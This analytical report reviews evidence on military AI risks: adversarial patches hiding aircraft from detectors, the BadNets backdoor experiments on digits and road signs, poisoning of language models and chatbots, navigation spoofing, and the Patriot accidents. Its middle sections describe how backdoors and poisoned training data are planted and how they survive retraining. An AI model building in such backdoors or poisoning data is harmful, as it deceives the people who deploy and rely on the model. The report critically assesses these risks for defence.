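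They used a public collection of about 2,800 satellite and aerial images and a detector called YOLOv2, to which they had full access. For each design they trained a patch on 2,200 image sections containing planes and tested it on 850 others, adding the patches to the images digitally. Covering part of a plane with anything makes it harder to detect, so they also tested patches of random coloured noise of the same size as a control. They scored the detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.

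| Patch | Size relative to the plane's bounding box | Average precision with noise | Average precision with the trained patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the plane | 20% of width and height | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the plane | 10% of width and height | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the plane | 20% of width and height | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch gave the more impressive result. It covered one hundredth of the box around the plane, which for a jet 15 metres long and wide is a 1.5-metre square. Random noise of the same size had little effect, so the pattern caused nearly all of the damage. Two smaller patches worked no better than one. A less colourful patch, which a person would be less likely to notice, was much less effective.

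In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) trained patches to mislead a detector while limiting how noticeable their colours could be. They present this as a way to hide large military assets. The Dutch result suggests that limiting the colours makes the patches less effective.

The brightness of a patch may not matter much in the workflow that Adhikari and colleagues had in mind, where software searches a mass of footage and passes only its detections to a human operator. The operator would spot a patched plane at once, but she won't see the picture if the software misses the plane. The operators in Puscas's scenario noticed the trick with the painted buses, but that example is less reassuring here because people can reject a false alarm far more easily than they can notice a missed detection.

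The team treated the detector's own output on the unaltered images as the correct answer, so the figures measure how many of those detections the patches removed. They don't count planes that YOLOv2 had already missed. This is a fair way to compare a patch with noise, but it doesn't show the detector's real accuracy.

The researchers also did not print a patch and lay it on an aircraft. They expected a printed patch to have a similar effect, because they had trained the patch with random rotation, noise and changes of contrast, and because other teams had hidden people from detectors with printed patterns. This expectation is reasonable but unproven. A patch on an airfield gets wet, wrinkles and fades, and the camera may be several kilometres away.

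### Backdoors from a supplier

An attacker who trains the model can build weaknesses into it instead of searching for them. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took the role of a dishonest trainer. They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on private test pictures.

In the experiment with handwritten digits, the trigger was a few bright pixels in one corner. The backdoored network's average error on ordinary digits was 0.48 per cent, slightly better than the 0.50 per cent of a network without the backdoor. It mislabelled more than 99 per cent of the digits that carried the trigger. The backdoor worked even when only a tenth of the training pictures contained the trigger.

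The road sign version used 8,612 American pictures and a full detector, so it avoids the hand-cropping that weakens the sticker experiment. The researchers tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The network classified between 90 and 94 per cent of stop signs with a trigger as speed limit signs. Almost all of the testing used digitally altered images, but for one physical check the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

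Gu and colleagues conclude that their backdoored networks would pass a customer's tests, and the average accuracy figures support this. On ordinary pictures, the detector without a backdoor was right 90.0 per cent of the time, and the backdoored ones scored between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. A customer might have noticed this drop by comparing the results for each class with those of a backdoor-free model. The attack is plausible because customers who outsource training usually have no such model.

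The backdoor also survived retraining for a different task. The researchers took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer might adapt a model downloaded from the internet. Its accuracy was 74.9 per cent on ordinary signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger. For a network without a backdoor, accuracy fell only from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent. When the researchers strengthened the backdoor before the retraining, the figures became 68.3 and 45.1 per cent. This attack was much weaker than the original, because it made the Swedish network unreliable but no longer let the attacker choose the wrong answer. The retraining also left the earlier layers unchanged, and retraining the whole network might have erased more of the backdoor.

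For a defence ministry, this experiment seems more worrying than the one with the turtle. The attacker needs a position in the supply chain, which is hard to get, but after that only has to put a simple mark on the target. There is no need to compute a pattern or worry much about how it will print.

A tenth of the training data is a lot to corrupt for an attacker who does not control the training. Work on large language models suggests that attackers may need far less, and that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data. *AI Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Makanju and Shao, puts the number at 100 to 500 for large models, citing a 2025 study by Souly and others. The figure is second-hand and comes from a survey of many threats, so it is best treated as an order of magnitude.

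Even so, it suggests that random checks could miss poisoned data. If 500 bad examples sit among 10 million, they make up 0.005 per cent, and a team that inspected 3,000 examples at random would have only a 14 per cent chance of seeing one. A military image collection is likely to be much smaller, so the same 500 would be easier to find there. A count measured on text also may not apply to pictures of vehicles. The risk is most direct for military systems built on a general language model, because developers gather much of the training text for such models from the open internet.

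### Blur, noise and glare

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, tested how systems handle unfamiliar conditions that nobody has arranged, which the attacks described so far do not show. He digitally degraded 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening, brightening and covering part of the picture, at ten strengths each. He then ran five standard networks on the results without retraining them.

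Lohn doubts both that neural networks perform well in familiar conditions and that they fail suddenly outside them, as the usual complaint about brittleness holds. Even on ordinary pictures, the best networks of the time made mistakes far more often than safety engineers would accept in a critical component. As the pictures got worse, accuracy mostly declined gradually. With one kind of blur, it fell steadily and then levelled off well above chance.

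All five networks coped worse with many small obstructions, such as snow, than with one large obstruction covering the same area. VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have similar designs, were fairly stable when the light changed. Inception-v3 was fairly stable against noise but poor in changed light. No network was the most robust in general, and a ranking made on noisy pictures would have misled someone choosing a network for a weapon that had to work in glare.

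Lohn also looks at published results for a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, which include human error rates for comparison. On one set of read news sentences, Deep Speech 2 got 3.1 per cent of words wrong and people got 5.0 per cent wrong. Both did worse on real recordings with background noise, but the system's error rate rose more, to 21.6 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for people.

A gradual rise in the average error rate can hide abrupt failures. If hot weather adds 10 to every reading, the heat-based recogniser still labels all the trucks correctly, but it mislabels a quarter of them if the weather adds 15 and half if it adds 20. Each truck's label switches from right to wrong at a single point. If the trucks all ran at about the same temperature, the recogniser would start mislabelling all of them at once. Lohn's curves are gradual partly because he averaged over 1,000 very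 different pictures.

All ten of his changes also only damaged the picture, and none moved the camera or introduced a new kind of object. His results therefore don't conflict with the failures that the Army Research Laboratory and General Simpson described, which involved new camera angles. A new viewpoint can remove the features that a network relies on, while moderate blur only weakens them.

### From a laboratory to a weapon

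An enemy trying to repeat these results in war would start with less than the researchers had:

| Experiment | Test | What the attacker had | What an enemy would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, Eykholt and colleagues | Physical, with hand-cropped pictures | Full access to the model | The weapon's model or a close copy, and a pattern that survives detection from the air |
| Turtle, Athalye and colleagues | Physical, two objects | Full access to the model | A pattern that works at vehicle size, at long range and under dirt |
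| Digits, Papernot and colleagues | Digital | Labels for thousands of chosen inputs | A captured or purchased recogniser, and a way to turn pixels into paint |
| Aircraft, Adhikari and colleagues | Digital | Full access to the model | A printed patch that works outdoors on the detector actually in use |
| Backdoor, Gu and colleagues | Digital, with one photographed sign | Control of training | A place in the supply chain, and the trigger on the target |

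All of these experiments used visible-light pictures. Many weapons also use infrared or radar, on which paint and printed colours may have little effect. None of the tests included a second sensor, software that tracks an object across many seconds, or an operator under pressure. The experiments therefore don't show whether a weapon that combines several of these could withstand a trick that fools its camera model, or whether it could fail in ways that the camera model alone would not.

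Laboratory results may also understate the danger. Adhikari and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one consumer graphics card to train each patch. A state could use thousands of times as much computing time and test its patches on real aircraft. Not knowing the enemy's model is also less of an obstacle than it seems. The Dutch team cites work by Wu and others in which patterns made for YOLO also fooled a detector of a different design, and a pattern trained against several detectors at once worked on a wider range of them. Nor does an attacker need an 80 per cent success rate, since many commanders would think a patch worth printing if it hid one launcher in five from a search.

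It would therefore be a mistake to generalise from the success rates, for example by writing in a risk assessment that stickers defeat recognisers 85 per cent of the time. But the experiments do show more generally that a model can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still have weaknesses that someone can find and use, because this held for road signs, digits, household objects and aircraft, and for networks of quite different designs.

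### UNIDIR's general claims

When it released *Known Unknowns*, UNIDIR said that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in real use exactly as they did in testing. Lohn's results support this, but they also strengthen the objection that engineers can estimate a failure rate without foreseeing each failure, at least for conditions such as blur that they can measure in advance.

UNIDIR's work also includes the claim that evasion is the most common attack on AI, which experiments cannot establish. Lohn notes that researchers publish thousands of papers a year on adversarial examples, but that number measures research, not attacks. Evasion is easy to study because anyone can download a network and alter a picture, while a realistic poisoning study means training models from scratch. Finding the most common attack would require counting real attacks, and the count might miss a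 successful backdoor because its victims would take it for an ordinary error. The claim also depends on how evasion is defined. If it includes every disguise that happens to confuse a classifier, it is probably common wherever armies use both camouflage and recognition software. If it includes only computed patterns, these experiments give no evidence that anyone has used one in war.

The claim that defences give only a short-lived advantage has better support. Papernot and colleagues report that their attack got past defences that had made earlier attacks harder, because they calculated it on the substitute, which had no such defence. Lohn writes that defences against adversarial examples often fail when attackers change their behaviour. He expects improvements against ordinary shift to last longer, because snowfall does not change in response to a classifier. In the stop-sign dispute, too,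 an attack that worked on one detector was announced about two months after the report that detectors resisted the stickers.

Later reviews still include this caution. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, a 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the American standards institute, lists defences against each type of attack and describes the limitations of those defences. The taxonomy now also covers attacks on AI agents and on the supply chains of generative models.

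But a defence that a graduate student could break in a month might still protect a force for a whole campaign. A researcher attacking a published defence can read how it works, try thousands of variations of the attack overnight and see the result of each. An opposing army has to print new patches, get them onto its vehicles and guess whether they worked, perhaps from whether the vehicles survive.

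## Field evidence: what has been seen in deployed systems

Satellite navigation spoofing is the best documented of these failures in deployed systems, mainly because airliners regularly encounter it. Evidence on distribution shift comes mostly from self-driving cars, evidence on over-reliance from a few closely investigated air defence accidents, and evidence on poisoning from chatbots and websites. Very little of this evidence concerns the learned target recognisers that UNIDIR's researchers worry about.

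### False positions in the sky

UNIDIR's *Electronic / Electromagnetic Counterspace Capabilities*, an entry in its space security lexicon, distinguishes jamming, which blocks a signal, from spoofing, which falsifies it. It describes both as generally reversible and hard to attribute, but lists no incidents. UNIDIR's *Space Security* (2026) lists the Institute's recent publications on space, and none of the abstracts from November 2023 to February 2026 mentions spoofing. The full studies may discuss it. The available figures on spoofing come mostly from aviation.

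Many of those figures combine jamming with spoofing. According to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the UN's civil aviation agency that Russian interference disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025. In April it affected more than 27 per cent of flights in the region. BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026) reports 379 cases in Latvian airspace in the first four months of 2026, 5 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Interference could have fallen slightly, or crews could be reporting it less because it has become routine.

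Growth rates are also hard to interpret, because sources disagree about what they measure. Avi-Go's *GPS Spoofing in Aviation Surged 193% Between 2023 and 2025* cites IATA, the airlines' association, for a rise of 193 per cent in spoofing and 67 per cent in jamming. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, also cites IATA but gives 193 per cent as the overall increase in interference. A drone designer needs to know which is right, because spoofing is harder for a drone to detect than jamming.

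RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) reports that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them while aircraft were approaching to land. It also quotes a belief that spoofing happens 50 times more often than reported. That would mean about 300,000 incidents, but the multiplier is an estimate and may vary by region.

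The clearest technical evidence is in *Observations of Spoofing* (2026), which uses the positions that aircraft broadcast. Near Smolensk in western Russia, aircraft have broadcast positions that form circles around the city. Over the Black Sea, their broadcasts have made them seem to be approaching airports. Noise would not produce such neat false tracks, so these cases are much better evidence of spoofing than a count of lost signals. Anyone with a suitable receiver can record the broadcasts, so it is hard for a government to conceal this kind of interference.

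Airliners are probably not the main target of satellite navigation interference. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), by CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, says interference affects civil flights mostly because they pass over or near conflict zones. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), links much of the Russian interference to the war in Ukraine. He thinks interference from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, is more likely to be offensive.

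There is much less evidence of what false signals do to military equipment. According to a 2026 Secure World Foundation report, as summarised by the trade magazine Inside GNSS, India interfered with satellite navigation in May 2025 to hamper Pakistani military aircraft. This establishes the purpose, but not whether any aircraft went off course. None of these counts shows how many drones or guided weapons have missed their targets because of a false position.

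The same report describes a better-documented effect on a device, the Starlink satellite internet terminal. During protests in Iran in January 2026, someone spoofed the terminals' GPS units, and the terminals lost between 30 and 80 per cent of their data packets. Users restored their connections by switching to a position that Starlink estimated by other means, and SpaceX later changed the software. A second source of position can therefore defeat a real attack, at least for a terminal that stays in one place. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* recommends a similar cross-check for airliners, using inertial systems and ground beacons. A drone over enemy territory can carry an inertial system but can't count on friendly beacons.

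### Self-driving cars that brake for nothing

Cummings turned to car crashes because armed forces do not openly share the problems they have with AI. In 50 per cent of the self-driving car crashes she analyses from California in 2023, another vehicle struck the automated car from behind, compared with around 30 per cent for human drivers. She attributes the difference to false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist and surprises the driver behind.

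These percentages are shares of crashes, so they don't show which kind of car gets hit from behind more often. Suppose human-driven cars have ten crashes per million miles and are hit from behind in three of them, while automated cars have four and are hit from behind in two. The automated cars' share is higher, at 50 per cent compared with 30, but they are hit from behind less often.

The link to false detections is also partly inferred. Cummings labels the category "possible" false detections, and a car might brake sharply for something real that the driver behind didn't notice. She says nobody knows what causes the false detections, though there is some evidence that shadows do, and low sun may blind the sensors. The crash reports therefore can't show whether distribution shift or a weak model was the cause.

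Another third of the crashes followed unexpected actions by other people. In the worst example, in San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then failed to detect her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to the kerb. It had no sensor for objects beneath it, although its accelerometers had registered a collision. The event was rare, but engineers could have designed the car to stay put after hitting someone, whatever its cameras detected.

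Missed detections made up 10 per cent of the crashes and planning mistakes 7 per cent. Cummings writes that designers had anticipated only these categories, and that the others emerged once the cars were on real roads. This may support Holland Michel's "known unknowns" less strongly than it appears to, because Cummings also writes that researchers have long known that these cars can detect obstacles that aren't there. Designers may instead have missed how often this would happen in traffic and what it would lead to, which road trials can reveal.

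A target recogniser that detects a nonexistent object could do more harm than a car that brakes for one, especially if the weapon fires without human approval. But the crash figures don't give an error rate for weapons. The cars also had help from remote human operators, which Cummings considers impractical for fast-moving weapons. General Simpson's account of a failing target recogniser is more directly relevant, but that system was experimental.

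### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Hawley (2017) describes both accidents in *Patriot Wars*. He is a psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, and he assessed the accidents for the Army's research laboratory.

The Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the Patriot's crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to a British inquiry cited in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents. They accepted the classification and fired.

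As a safeguard, commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a missile could launch. Some days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F-18. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

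Hawley blames the Army for trusting the Patriot system naively and training its crews too briefly, with too many rote drills. Puscas, who cites him, attributes the accidents to a mixture of causes, "though not to a failure of the system itself". That understates the system's role, since it misclassified one aircraft and reported a missile that wasn't there. *Machine Failing* adds that a Defense Science Board task force found that the Patriot's technology for telling friend from foe performed poorly, as it already had in training. Puscas may mean that no component broke, but the crews' trust was fatal because the system gave them wrong information.

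The false missile track also shows that false data can arise without enemy action. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when several operated close together and followed the same aircraft. Both accidents are good evidence of how people rely on automation in combat, but neither involved machine learning, so they provide little evidence of how learned models fail.

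Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* counts three incidents in 12, because it includes an F-16 whose pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to his plane. The resulting shares are 18 and 25 per cent. They don't give the chance that a Patriot would attack a passing friendly aircraft, because neither count includes the friendly aircraft that flew past safely.

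At least one of these fatal accidents was foreseeable, because it came from a known fault. Testers had found that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army did not correct the problem, and training did not cover it. Hawley had also warned about over-reliance on automation in air defence in a 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. The ghost tracks were harder to foresee.

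Over-reliance explains the *Vincennes* case less well. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the Iranian airliner was climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. One reconstruction in *Machine Failing* suggests that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong plane. If so, more scepticism about the computer's altitude readings might not have helped, but an alert about the changed number could have.

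In December 2024, an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Nobody can count this case as evidence of over-reliance without knowing what the ship's computers displayed and how the crew used that information.

### Poisoned websites and chatbots

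Hershkovitz (2026) calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for an Israeli research institute with support from the country's cyber directorate and defence ministry. None of the four prominent cases he gives involves a fielded military system. Someone may have poisoned one, but his claim rests on civilian evidence.

Only some of that evidence involves hostile actors. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour through what they said to it. Tay was a real product, but few armed forces would let a weapon adapt to the public in this way. In a 2018 research study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, small changes to medical data misdirected a model. A 2023 case involving Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, showed how small changes to public sources could enter training data. These two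 cases, like the laboratory experiments, show what an attacker could do.

Hershkovitz's remaining case is the Pravda network, a campaign he links to the Russian state. The network has placed manipulated material on the open web, including in several language editions of Wikipedia, and developers may later collect it to train language models. The material's effect on any given model is harder to establish than its existence. It could also influence human readers directly, so its presence online doesn't prove that the network was targeting AI.

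If a chatbot repeats a false claim from the network, it may have learned the claim in training or found it by searching the web. Hershkovitz's definition of poisoning covers both. The narrower definition requires tampering with training data, so it excludes search results, which leave the model unchanged. A tester could check where the claim came from by asking the same question with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from the search. If it persists, the model probably learned it in training, though possibly from another site that had copied it.

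An intelligence agency that uses a language model can block a bad website immediately, but removing what the model has already learned may require retraining. The agency would learn little from either remedy about an image recogniser on a drone, which developers build from different data.

### What the record leaves out

A failure enters the public record only if someone notices it, identifies the cause and publishes the result. This is much more likely for some failures than for others. Airliners broadcast their false positions to anyone listening. The Tornado's crew belonged to an ally, and the British defence ministry held its own inquiry. If a drone mistakes a farmer's truck for a tank in a place no investigator can reach, its owner may record a successful strike and never learn of the mistake.

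Poisoning is especially easy to miss because the victims of a backdoor may mistake it for an ordinary error. Hershkovitz also warns of "dormant" poisoning, which has no effect until a crisis or a chosen trigger. If attackers had poisoned 20 military models, and each case had a 5 per cent chance of discovery and, once discovered, a 10 per cent chance of publication, the chance that the public would have heard of none of them would be 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a lack of public reports is weak evidence that no poisoning has happened.

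Secrecy biases the record in more than one direction. A government whose drone crosses a border has a reason to blame enemy spoofing for its own navigation error. Companies also rarely have much incentive to share their failures. Cummings says self-driving car firms do not share best practices, whereas accident reports helped commercial airlines solve their problems with automation in the 1990s. An armed force could share some findings with allies in confidence, as a first step towards the incident records that a state might have a duty to keep.

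### How UNIDIR's emphasis compares

Puscas's 2023 taxonomy is UNIDIR's fullest catalogue of these risks, and its emphasis differs from that of the field record:

| Problem | Evidence outside the laboratory | Place in Puscas's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| False navigation signals | False positions broadcast by airliners; disrupted Starlink terminals | No category of its own |
| Over-reliance on automation | The Patriot accidents | A main part of human–machine interaction |
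| False detection and shift | Crashes of self-driving cars, with uncertain causes | Shift comes under safety, as a form of brittleness |
| Poisoning | Tay and the Pravda network; no weapon among Hershkovitz's four cases | An integrity attack, under cybersecurity |
| Evasion | No attack on a fielded weapon among the cases described here | An integrity attack, and "the most common form of attack" |

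Puscas notes that integrity attacks have received the most attention in policy debates. She reports an estimate that only about 1 per cent of academic AI research deals with safety, and that much of this concerns adversarial examples, which in many contexts are "not the most plausible" attack. That judgement is in tension with her claim that evasion is the most common attack.

Giving navigation spoofing so little space is defensible, since spoofing can mislead a receiver that contains no AI. But a defence ministry buys a whole drone, so the taxonomy would be a poor checklist for buying one unless the ministry added navigation.

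Field evidence alone shouldn't determine priorities. A spoofer has to keep transmitting and affects only receivers within range, while one poisoned model could put the same backdoor in every drone that runs it. A ministry has good reason to address navigation spoofing first, because it is happening now and an independent source of position can help. It should still examine its training data and suppliers, because it would be unlikely to discover poisoning without such checks.

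## Exercises, consultations and conferences

A ministry is unlikely to check its training data and suppliers unless its officials take the danger seriously and have the means to act. Between 2020 and 2025 UNIDIR used exercises, a roundtable, a conference and a series of regional meetings to ask officials and experts about military AI. Their answers are good evidence of what they fear, what they know and which safeguards they would accept, but little evidence of how large a technical risk is, because opinions don't measure how often systems fail.

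### Table-top exercises, 2020 to 2021

*Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes six regional exercises that UNIDIR ran between September 2020 and June 2021. The 198 participants came from 75 countries and had technical, military or legal expertise. Governments nominated some of them, and UNIDIR invited the rest as independent experts. The organisers wanted to know how adding autonomy would affect the process that leads to an attack, and which circumstances call for more human control.

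They divided the last part of an attack into five steps: finding the target, tracking it, making final checks, engaging it and assessing the result. For each step, participants chose the most suitable of four levels of control, from an operator doing everything to a system working without supervision. They did this first in the abstract and then for four fictional scenarios, which were all set on land in a war between two states but differed in the type of target and the risk to civilians. Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what would be useful, and lawyers what would be legal.

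The technical experts commonly expected AI to remain highly brittle in real-world use for the foreseeable future, even when inputs were only slightly unexpected. This goes further than Lohn's experiments, in which accuracy mostly fell gradually as pictures got worse. The experts had probably read many of the same papers, so their agreement is closer to a summary of existing research than to new evidence. Their forecast also dates from 2021, and the organisers had told participants to assume only incremental progress over the next five to ten years.

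The experts also explained that a system is more autonomous when it takes more features of its environment into account, processes more data and makes more complex decisions. By that definition, a more autonomous system has more data that could be wrong. In Persi Paoli and colleagues' example, a drone that loses its radio link counts down, flies to a preset area and follows a fixed procedure, such as landing. A more autonomous drone might pick its own landing site, away from people and buildings. A false navigation signal could mislead either drone, but an outdated map of a village would mainly affect the second.

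The exercises could show little about how participants would deal with poisoning, because the organisers left out the development, testing and review of weapons to save time. An attacker who tampers with training data acts before the five steps begin. The organisers also left out surveillance systems, so Holland Michel's example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports an area clear of civilians would not have come up.

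### Data practices become a priority

In March 2024 UNIDIR held the first Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in Bellagio, Italy. Microsoft supported the project. According to UNIDIR's summary of *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, participants reviewed how armed forces and security services were using AI and identified six areas that needed specific guidance: knowledge and capacity-building, trust-building, the human element, data practices, life cycle management and destabilisation. The policy brief, by Afina and Persi Paoli (2024), was meant to inform the September 2024 summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023.

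The Bellagio list suggests that specialists had come to see data as a subject in its own right, as Kostopoulos had wanted in 2019. But "data practices" covers everything from record-keeping to sabotage, so listing it doesn't show that participants were particularly worried about poisoning.

### The Geneva conference, March 2025

The six priorities shaped the programme of UNIDIR's first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, held in Geneva on 27 and 28 March 2025. It was open to all and brought together diplomats, researchers, companies and civil society groups. Afina and Mannsperger's technical report on the conference appeared in *Benchmark II* in June 2026.

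Calum Inverarity of the Open Data Institute facilitated the session on data, which covered three questions. Where did the data come from, and in what circumstances were they collected? How have they been processed or combined with other data, and which laws apply? How can an organisation share them with allies or open them to outside scrutiny? An armed force that could answer the first two questions would have a better chance of tracing poisoned records to their source, though knowing a record's source doesn't prove that it is correct.

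Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry gave the most practical account, saying that in the ministry's experience, governing data takes roughly 80 per cent of the effort needed to make an AI system work. The report doesn't explain how anyone measured effort, so the figure is best read as an experienced manager's estimate. The Dutch let each military command govern its own data within central rules, reasoning that the people who use a system know most about the data it needs. The ministry also found that tens of thousands of its personnel were using public chatbots that were not designed for sensitive government information, and it responded by developing a chatbot cut off from the internet.

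Kazuo Noguchi of Hitachi America divided the data life cycle into 11 stages, compared with Kostopoulos's four, and argued that the same drone footage comes under different legal rules in peace and in war. Afina and Mannsperger treat this mainly as a legal and ethical problem, but it is also a technical one, because the start of fighting may cause a distribution shift for a model trained on peacetime footage.

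Two researchers from the Peace Research Institute Oslo described a similar problem in a civilian system, a public health forecasting model that was accurate at first but later overestimated cases by 140 per cent. Its users lost trust in it and eventually stopped using it. The researchers used the case to argue for continuous monitoring after deployment. The case doesn't show how quickly a military model would go wrong, and an armed force may find errors harder to detect, since the health forecasters could compare their predictions with later case counts.

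Troels Boe, an adviser to Denmark's technology ambassador, discussed how jamming gives drone makers a reason to build more autonomous drones. A drone that steers by a stored map of the terrain can keep flying after it loses contact with its operator, but the map may be wrong if shelling has changed the landscape.

### Attacks on confidence

The session on technical validation covered tests for reliability, robustness and security, as well as attackers' aims. Afina and Mannsperger write that an adversarial attack may be meant to make decision makers doubt an AI system rather than to break it. If commanders hesitate over the system's outputs, a process designed to run at machine speed slows down.

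A simplified example shows why this might work. Suppose a recogniser raises 100 alarms a day, and an operator spends one minute on each if she trusts the system and ten if she checks it against other sources. If she discovers that an enemy caused two false alarms and starts checking everything, her daily work grows from 100 minutes to 1,000, or nearly 17 hours. Falsifying 2 per cent of the alarms thus eliminates all the time she saved by trusting the system. A false claim to have planted a backdoor could have a similar effect without any false alarms, because no test can fully rule one out.

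The report's example fits the argument less well. A false detection enters a system that warns of an enemy's preparations, and the resulting intelligence assessment spreads through allied networks before anyone finds the mistake. Such an attack could exploit too much trust at first, and too little later, when the allies learn of the mistake and wonder what else is wrong. Training operators to be more suspicious would help only with the first problem.

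Doubt can also be justified. The Oslo researchers had worked with a conflict forecasting system that its intended users did not trust, although its predictions were measurably accurate. They concluded that the users were right, because the system was opaque and nobody knew how it could fail. Operators should likewise rely less on a recogniser after a real attack. An attack on confidence does extra damage only if it lowers their trust further than the facts justify. If investigators can establish that the false alarms all came from one sensor, the operator can check that sensor's alarms and keep trusting the rest.

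Ben Fawcett of Advai, a company that sells testing of AI systems, led the session. Advai also supported the conference, and David Sully, who also works there, argued on another panel that organisations buying AI lack the skills to find out how it fails. Both men were describing a need that their company meets. They may well be right, and their work should have taught them a good deal about how to break AI systems. But Afina and Mannsperger call failure under adversarial pressure "a present operational reality" without giving a military incident to support it. The argument about confidence is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving two groups of operators the same recogniser, warning one group that an enemy may have tampered with it, and measuring how much slower that group is and how many more errors it catches.

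### Five regional consultations, 2025

Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened five regional consultations before the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026. UNIDIR facilitated them in Seoul in May 2025, Geneva and Islamabad in June, Nairobi in August and New York in December. Governments discussed the opportunities and risks they saw in military AI, their national policies and the future of REAIM. Companies, academics and civil society groups joined some sessions. Afina, who attended all five consultations, reported their conclusions in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* in February 2026.

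Data practices came up in several of the themed sessions, though none was specifically about them. In discussions of procurement, participants wanted suppliers to disclose where their data came from, how they had tested a system and whether they had used synthetic data. In discussions of nuclear command systems, participants worried about poisoning and about quiet cyber operations that might corrupt data before anyone switched a system on. They also mentioned poisoning among the weaknesses that could lead AI to destabilise a region.

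Afina reports no incidents behind these fears. The fears show that poisoning has become a familiar worry in diplomatic discussions, but they don't confirm UNIDIR's earlier warnings, because some participants may have learned about the problem from UNIDIR's reports.

Participants had more direct knowledge of their dependence on foreign suppliers. Most of the states consulted expected to buy military AI from abroad and worried that it would not suit local conditions. African participants pointed to a shortage of local datasets. The danger includes ordinary distribution shift, though participants often described it as bias or a failure to reflect local values. For example, the heat-based recogniser would mislabel some trucks if a supplier trained it in a cool country and sold it to a hot one. A buyer with access to the training data could predict these errors but would still need local examples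 to correct them.

In West Asia and the Middle East, where government agencies do much of the research, participants stressed state control over data, from processing to deletion, and feared outside interference with systems used near sensitive borders. European and North American participants described a growing defence AI industry, driven partly by the war in Ukraine. In Latin America and the Caribbean, participants said the region lacked an established community of experts, and several states objected to presenting greater lethality as an "opportunity".

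### What buyers would ask for

UNIDIR also ran a procurement exercise at each consultation. Participants played officials who had two months, during an escalating conflict, to buy three AI systems: one for electronic warfare, a swarm of surveillance drones, and software to support commanders' decisions. For each system, they voted for three of ten safeguards. One option was full access to pre-deployment information, including training data and test protocols.

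Afina publishes each region's votes only as percentages, but the number of voters can be estimated from them. Latin American shares for electronic warfare include 12.5, 20.8 and 29.2 per cent, which fit 3, 5 and 7 votes out of 24, or eight people with three votes each. The table gives similar estimates for the other regions, along with the share of votes for full access to information. If everyone in a region had chosen that safeguard, its share would be 33.3 per cent.

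| Region | Estimated voters | Electronic warfare | Drone swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43–45 | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% |
| Asia-Pacific | 31–32 | 15.8% | 17.4% | 14.7% |
| West Asia and Middle East | 22–23 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| Europe and North America | 10–11 | 6.7% | 9.4% | 3.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8–9 | 0% | 12.5% | 14.8% |

For electronic warfare, about 28 of 45 African voters chose access to information, compared with two of ten in Europe and North America. This fits the idea that states with their own AI industry worry less about what a foreign seller might hide. But the smaller groups had so few voters that one person changing one vote would move a share by three or four percentage points. The European and North American figures for decision support add up to only 93.4 per cent across the ten safeguards, so about two votes seem to be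 missing.

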